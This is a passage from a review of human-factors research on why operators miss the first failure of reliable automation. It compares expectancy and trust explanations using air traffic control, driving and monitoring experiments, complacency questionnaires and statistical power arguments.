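Most experiments change people's expectations by letting the automation work or fail, which also changes how much practice people get with failures. Bowden and colleagues avoided this in their 2023 air traffic control experiment, described earlier, by setting the expected reliability through instructions alone. Each person using the automation met one conflict that it missed. People were better at detecting this conflict if it came while they expected low reliability.

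This is the most direct evidence for the expectancy account. Nobody had seen the automation fail, so the people who did better can't have learned what a failure looked like. The result also shows that expectations can be tied to particular times, as they often are at work. A controller who knows that a conflict detector is less reliable in bad weather can watch it most closely during storms, which is more practical than watching it closely all day.

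It is still somewhat uncertain why the instructions worked. People told that automation is currently unreliable may take this as a request to watch it more closely, even if they don't definitely expect it to fail. The instructions also changed trust, which was higher when people expected high reliability. Because there was only one failure, the experiment can't show whether a real first failure raises expectations as much as the instructions did.

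The study also found that the automation reduced people's workload, but they did no better on the tasks they still performed by hand, and they felt less engaged. This fits poorly with the idea that they had sensibly shifted their attention from watching for conflicts to more useful work. That work should then have improved, unless they were already doing it about as well as they could.

Instructions may also change beliefs more than behaviour. *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use* reports two studies in which people were told that automation was more or less reliable than it was. Those given too low a figure continued to underrate the automation throughout, while those given too high a figure had corrected their impression after the first day. Yet the groups differed little in how much they used the automation. This doesn't contradict Bowden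 and colleagues, because using automation isn't the same as catching its failures, but it suggests that a change in expectation may not always change behaviour.

The effect of a pessimistic description seems to last longer than that of an optimistic one, so a trainer who understates a system's reliability might keep people expecting more failures for days. But those people would be wrong about the machine, and might eventually discover that the trainer had misled them.

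### Missing a failure in plain view

In 1997, Duley and colleagues tested whether people miss automation failures because they rarely look at the automated display. They put the display where people had to look, by superimposing it on the one they were using for their manual work. People still missed failures, which suggests that rarely looking at the display is not the only cause.

This result is hard to explain with a theory that is only about eye movements. It also weakens the defence that checking wasn't worth the effort, because people no longer had to look away from their other work to check. Checking still took some effort, since people had to think about the marker they were steering with a joystick, and had to compare a gauge's reading with the normal range as well as look at it. But the effort of moving the eyes, which the effort term in SEEV describes, was largely gone.

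The finding agrees with the results from Berlin and the Volvo test track, where some people looked at the evidence and still failed to act on it. The controllers who missed a conflict did look at their radar less, so in some tasks neglecting to look is part of the problem, though not all of it.

Expectancy could still explain misses in plain view if it affects what people take in as well as where they look. Someone who is sure that a gauge is normal may need only a glance to confirm it, and a glance may be too brief to show that they are wrong. The SEEV formula doesn't make this claim, and counts of eye movements can't test it. A better test would combine the two experiments by keeping Duley and colleagues' superimposed display and changing only what people hear about its reliability. If those who expected failures caught more of them while looking at the same spot, expectancy would have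 to affect more than where people look.

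## Do operators miss the first failure because they trust the automation too much?

According to the trust account, operators come to trust a machine after an hour of faultless work, so they rely on it more and check it less. When the machine fails, their trust takes a while to fall, which is called trust inertia, so they still check too little. This is close to what most people mean by complacency, and it fits Bailey and Scerbo's finding that people monitored automation less well when they trusted it more.

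The expectancy account doesn't require operators to have any opinion of the automation. An automated engine monitor can miss a fault only when one occurs, so if engines almost never break down, an operator can reasonably think a missed fault unlikely even with a low opinion of the monitor. An operator can also trust automation without estimating the odds of a missed fault. Lee and See argue that people come to trust automation through analogy and feeling as well as reasoning, so a newcomer may trust a system because it resembles one they liked.

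Trust ratings often blur this distinction. In a mind-wandering experiment reported in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018) asked people how much they trusted an autopilot and explained that they meant its ability to work without errors. The answers were therefore close to estimates of the failure rate. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* treats performance as only one of three dimensions of trust, along with process (how the automation works) and purpose (what its designers meant it to do).

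### Predictions that separate the two accounts

| Situation | If trust causes the misses | If low expectancy causes them |
|---|---|---|
| A supervisor says the automation is excellent but will probably fail in the next ten minutes | Checking changes little | Checking rises for ten minutes |
| The operator notices one failure, and the automation then works well | Checking falls again as trust returns | Checking falls again as another failure comes to seem less likely |
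| A new system replaces the old one in a plant that rarely has faults | Checking rises until the new system has earned trust | Checking stays low, because faults are still rare |
| People rate their trust and the chance of a failure just before it happens | Trust predicts misses even among people who gave the same estimate | The estimate predicts misses, and trust adds nothing |

Bowden and colleagues' 2023 experiment comes closest to testing the first row. People caught the failure more often when told to expect low reliability, but those instructions also lowered their trust in the automation. An experimenter could avoid this by telling participants that someone will switch the automation off at some point as a drill, which gives them no reason to distrust it.

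The evidence on a single noticed failure does not fit well with the trust explanation. In the Berlin experiment with an early wrong diagnosis, people kept up their extra checking even after regaining some of their trust. Trust can also return quickly: twenty drivers in *How Can I Trust You* trusted their automated car less after its first failure, but their ratings had risen again within ten seconds of the end of a second. If checking simply followed trust, any benefit from these failures would have begun to fade almost at once.

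The prediction about a new system is harder to test than it looks, because people may trust the replacement based on its maker's reputation. The experiments described so far can't test the prediction, since each person used only one system.

The length of the faultless run might also help distinguish the accounts. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, people took repeated drives in a reliable car, and their trust rose slightly over the early drives, then stayed fairly level. If trust controls checking, checking should level off too, rather than keep falling as each faultless drive gives people a little more reason to think a failure unlikely. When the system finally failed, at the end of the last drive, 19 of the 22 drivers intervened only after they had passed a speed-limit sign and were breaking the limit. Two hit an obstacle. All 22 had taken the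 same reliable drives, so their late responses fit either account.

### Ratings taken after the failure

In *Near-Perfect Automation* (Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues, 2023), 73 people monitored three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only two errors, a miss and a false alarm. Thirty-four per cent caught the miss (Wilson interval about 24 to 46 per cent), and 67 per cent caught the false alarm. Trust rose among people who didn't detect the failures and fell among those who did.

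Trust can rise when operators miss a failure, so ratings taken afterwards can't show whether trust caused the miss. In a 2004 experiment, Bagheri and Jamieson found that poorer detection of automation failures did not go with higher trust. If the ratings came after the task, this is a stronger objection to the trust account than it would otherwise be, because people who missed more failures should have reported more trust even if trust had no effect on monitoring. A single experiment could still miss a modest relationship.

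The eye-movement evidence has the same timing problem. Foroughi and colleagues found that people who caught the false alarm moved their eyes in a more complex pattern from one minute before it to one minute after. But in the second minute, anyone who had noticed the failure had a reason to look around.

Some researchers use gaze as a measure of trust. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes the usual assumption that people who look at the automation more often trust it less. With that measure, less trusting people will almost inevitably catch more failures, because people who look more see more, and the result would not be evidence about their attitudes. A link between trust ratings and gaze can support the trust account only if the two are measured separately. *Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust* (2025) reports some evidence of such a link. Among 34 people who drove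 with and without automation, higher trust was associated with longer and more frequent looks at displays inside the car, especially a tablet.

People don't seem to adjust their attention very finely, however. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people monitored several automated displays that were 70, 85 or 95 per cent reliable. They overlooked automation misses about 2.5 times as often as false alarms. But neither their detection of failures nor their gaze depended much on a display's reliability, although both accounts predict that people will neglect the most reliable display. Participants may have formed one opinion of the whole system, or they may have been too busy to learn which display made the most errors.

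### Ratings taken a few minutes before

Griffiths and colleagues avoided the problem of later ratings by collecting trust ratings throughout a session. Their first such study, *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2022), tested 102 people in simulated air traffic control with automation that resolved conflicts between aircraft. As the trust account predicts, people were slower to deal with the next conflict that the automation missed when their trust had risen above their own average. The delay was greatest among people who trusted the automation more than others did, at about 9.8 seconds for each extra point of trust.

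The result did not replicate when the same researchers repeated the test with another 102 students in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. They also gave a further 102 students an aid that only highlighted possible conflicts. The simulation paused every three minutes for people to rate their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. The automation failed on 6 of 30 conflicts, on average about three minutes after a set of ratings. Trust had no significant effect among people using the original automation. Across both groups, people were more likely to catch a conflict the automation had missed when their trust was above their own average.

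The statistical model gives these effects as changes in odds. The last column converts them to probabilities for someone who would otherwise have a 60 per cent chance of resolving the conflict.

| One-point rise above the person's own average | Odds of resolving the missed conflict | Chance, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Divided by 1.75 | 46% |
| Fatigue | Divided by 1.40 | 52% |
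| Trust | Multiplied by 1.36 | 67% |

The researchers suggest that a rise in trust may reflect a better understanding of when the aid would make a mistake. Alternatively, operators might have lost trust because they were already performing poorly. When they missed a conflict, an alert sounded and the aircraft turned yellow, so they knew they had missed it. Someone performing poorly for a while might therefore lose trust after one miss, then miss the next conflict because they were still performing poorly. The researchers also analysed each state in a separate model, so some of the apparent effect of low trust could be due to fatigue or high workload.

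When the analysis accounted for the kind of automation, people who trusted it more than others did were no slower and no less accurate. People whose automation resolved conflicts trusted it more than people using the other kind, by nearly one standard deviation, and took 12.1 seconds longer to deal with the conflicts it missed. Those two differences don't establish that trust caused the delay, because automation that does more of the work also changes what people do throughout the session, which could slow them however much they trust it.

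These studies don't isolate the first failure, since each person in the 2025 experiment experienced six failures and the analysis combined them. They are still the best evidence on whether trust measured beforehand predicts what happens next, but their results contradict each other.

### Are some people prone to complacency?

A trust rating describes someone's attitude to one machine. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (1993), Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman tried to measure something more lasting, a person's general potential for complacency. They started with 100 statements and kept 16, which people rated from strong disagreement to strong agreement. One was about feeling safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller. Answers from 139 people fell into four groups, which the researchers called confidence, reliance, trust and safety.

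Most of these statements are about whether automation is good, but someone can think aircraft landing systems have made flying safer and still check one carefully. Some items also mention technology that has nearly disappeared, such as video recorders. Later researchers have often combined all the items into one score, even though they fall into four groups. The published article lists only 12 of the 16 items.

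*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* therefore proposed ten new statements, most of them about situations where people are busy. Among 475 people recruited online, the answers formed two scales, one about using automation to reduce workload and the other about monitoring it. Only the monitoring scale was significantly related to how often people said they would check automation in imaginary situations. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.42, so the scale accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in those answers.

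That result is respectable for a questionnaire, but the outcome was also measured by questionnaire. People who like to think of themselves as careful will give careful answers to both. Nobody in this sample had to monitor anything or catch a failure after an hour without one. Still, the monitoring scale predicted the outcome answers better than general trust in machines did, which suggests that willingness to check is at least partly separate from trust.

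The same article describes another trait, the belief that automation either works perfectly or doesn't work at all, which may matter more after the first failure than before it. In earlier research, people who held this belief more strongly lost more trust after automation errors, while high expectations of automation made no significant difference. The trait could help explain why some people lose much more trust than others after the first failure.

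Even an excellent personality scale could explain only the differences between people, because a lasting trait is the same at every failure. In the 2025 air traffic experiment, about 63 per cent of the variation in whether people resolved missed conflicts, and about 85 per cent of the variation in response time, was within individuals, from one failure to the next. Some of this variation within individuals must come from differences between the conflicts themselves.

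### Why trust might matter and still not predict a miss

Even if trust causes misses, the correlation between the two can be weak, because each person either catches or misses the first failure only once, and the result depends heavily on chance. Suppose half the people in an experiment trust the automation strongly and have a 60 per cent chance of missing its first failure, while the other half trust it less and have a 40 per cent chance. Even if the experiment measured trust perfectly, its correlation with missing the failure would be only 0.2.

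A study would need about 194 people, 97 in each half, to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. The near-perfect automation experiment had 73 people, which would give only about a 40 per cent chance. A small study that finds no link between trust and misses is therefore weak evidence against the trust explanation.

After a long faultless run, trust ratings may bunch near the top of the scale. If nearly everyone answers 8 or 9 just before the failure, there is little variation in the ratings to help predict who will miss it, even if high trust is why so many people do. To test whether trust is the cause, an experimenter has to lower it in one group, for example by telling them unflattering but irrelevant things about the system's maker, and then check that their estimates of the system's failure rate haven't changed.

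People's trust ratings can also differ from their behaviour. A busy nurse, for example, may rely on an infusion pump without trusting it. An experimenter who asks only about trust may find that sceptical people miss failures, and wrongly conclude that attitudes don't matter when a heavy workload kept those people from acting on their doubts.

### Tiredness, wandering thoughts and unfamiliar failures

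Some misses would probably happen whatever people thought of the automation. The vigilance decrement explains why four of the students who worked without automation in Thackray and Touchstone's experiment missed a conflict late in the session. But it can't account for the results of Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's engine-monitoring experiment, where people did so much worse when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied, since both groups worked for the same length of time.

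Mind wandering may explain part of the decline over a session. In Gouraud and colleagues' experiment, 16 people supervised an autopilot that steered a drone around obstacles. The autopilot turned the wrong way at 27 of 67 groups of obstacles on one day and at 5 of 67 on another. About every two minutes, participants reported where their attention had been. They reported thoughts unrelated to the task in 30 per cent of answers in the first ten minutes and 47 per cent in the last ten.

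People trusted the less reliable autopilot less, but their minds wandered about as often with either one, and wandering wasn't related to trust. Sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest relationship, but if the finding holds, sceptical operators' minds will wander as readily as trusting operators' minds. Mind wandering could also help to explain why operators miss failures that are in plain view. When people's minds wandered, they rated the work as less demanding and their pupils were smaller, and pupils were measured only while people were looking at the main screen.

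Loss of situation awareness better explains what goes wrong after an operator notices the failure. A controller may see at once that the automation has left a conflict unresolved but still have to work out where both aircraft are going. Neither trust nor low expectation of failure explains that delay once the controller is attending to the problem. Lack of skill could cause the same delay, so researchers need to measure it separately. In *Operator selection for human-automation teaming*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024) tested manual skill by having people judge whether pairs of aircraft were in conflict.

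Finally, people may miss a first failure because they don't know what it looks like. This would explain why AutoCAMS users who had seen the automation miss faults in training did better the next time it missed one, but not when it gave a wrong diagnosis. Showing people a recording of the failure without saying how often it happens could test this idea. The video in the Volvo drivers' class wasn't a good test, because drivers could already recognise a garbage bag in the road.
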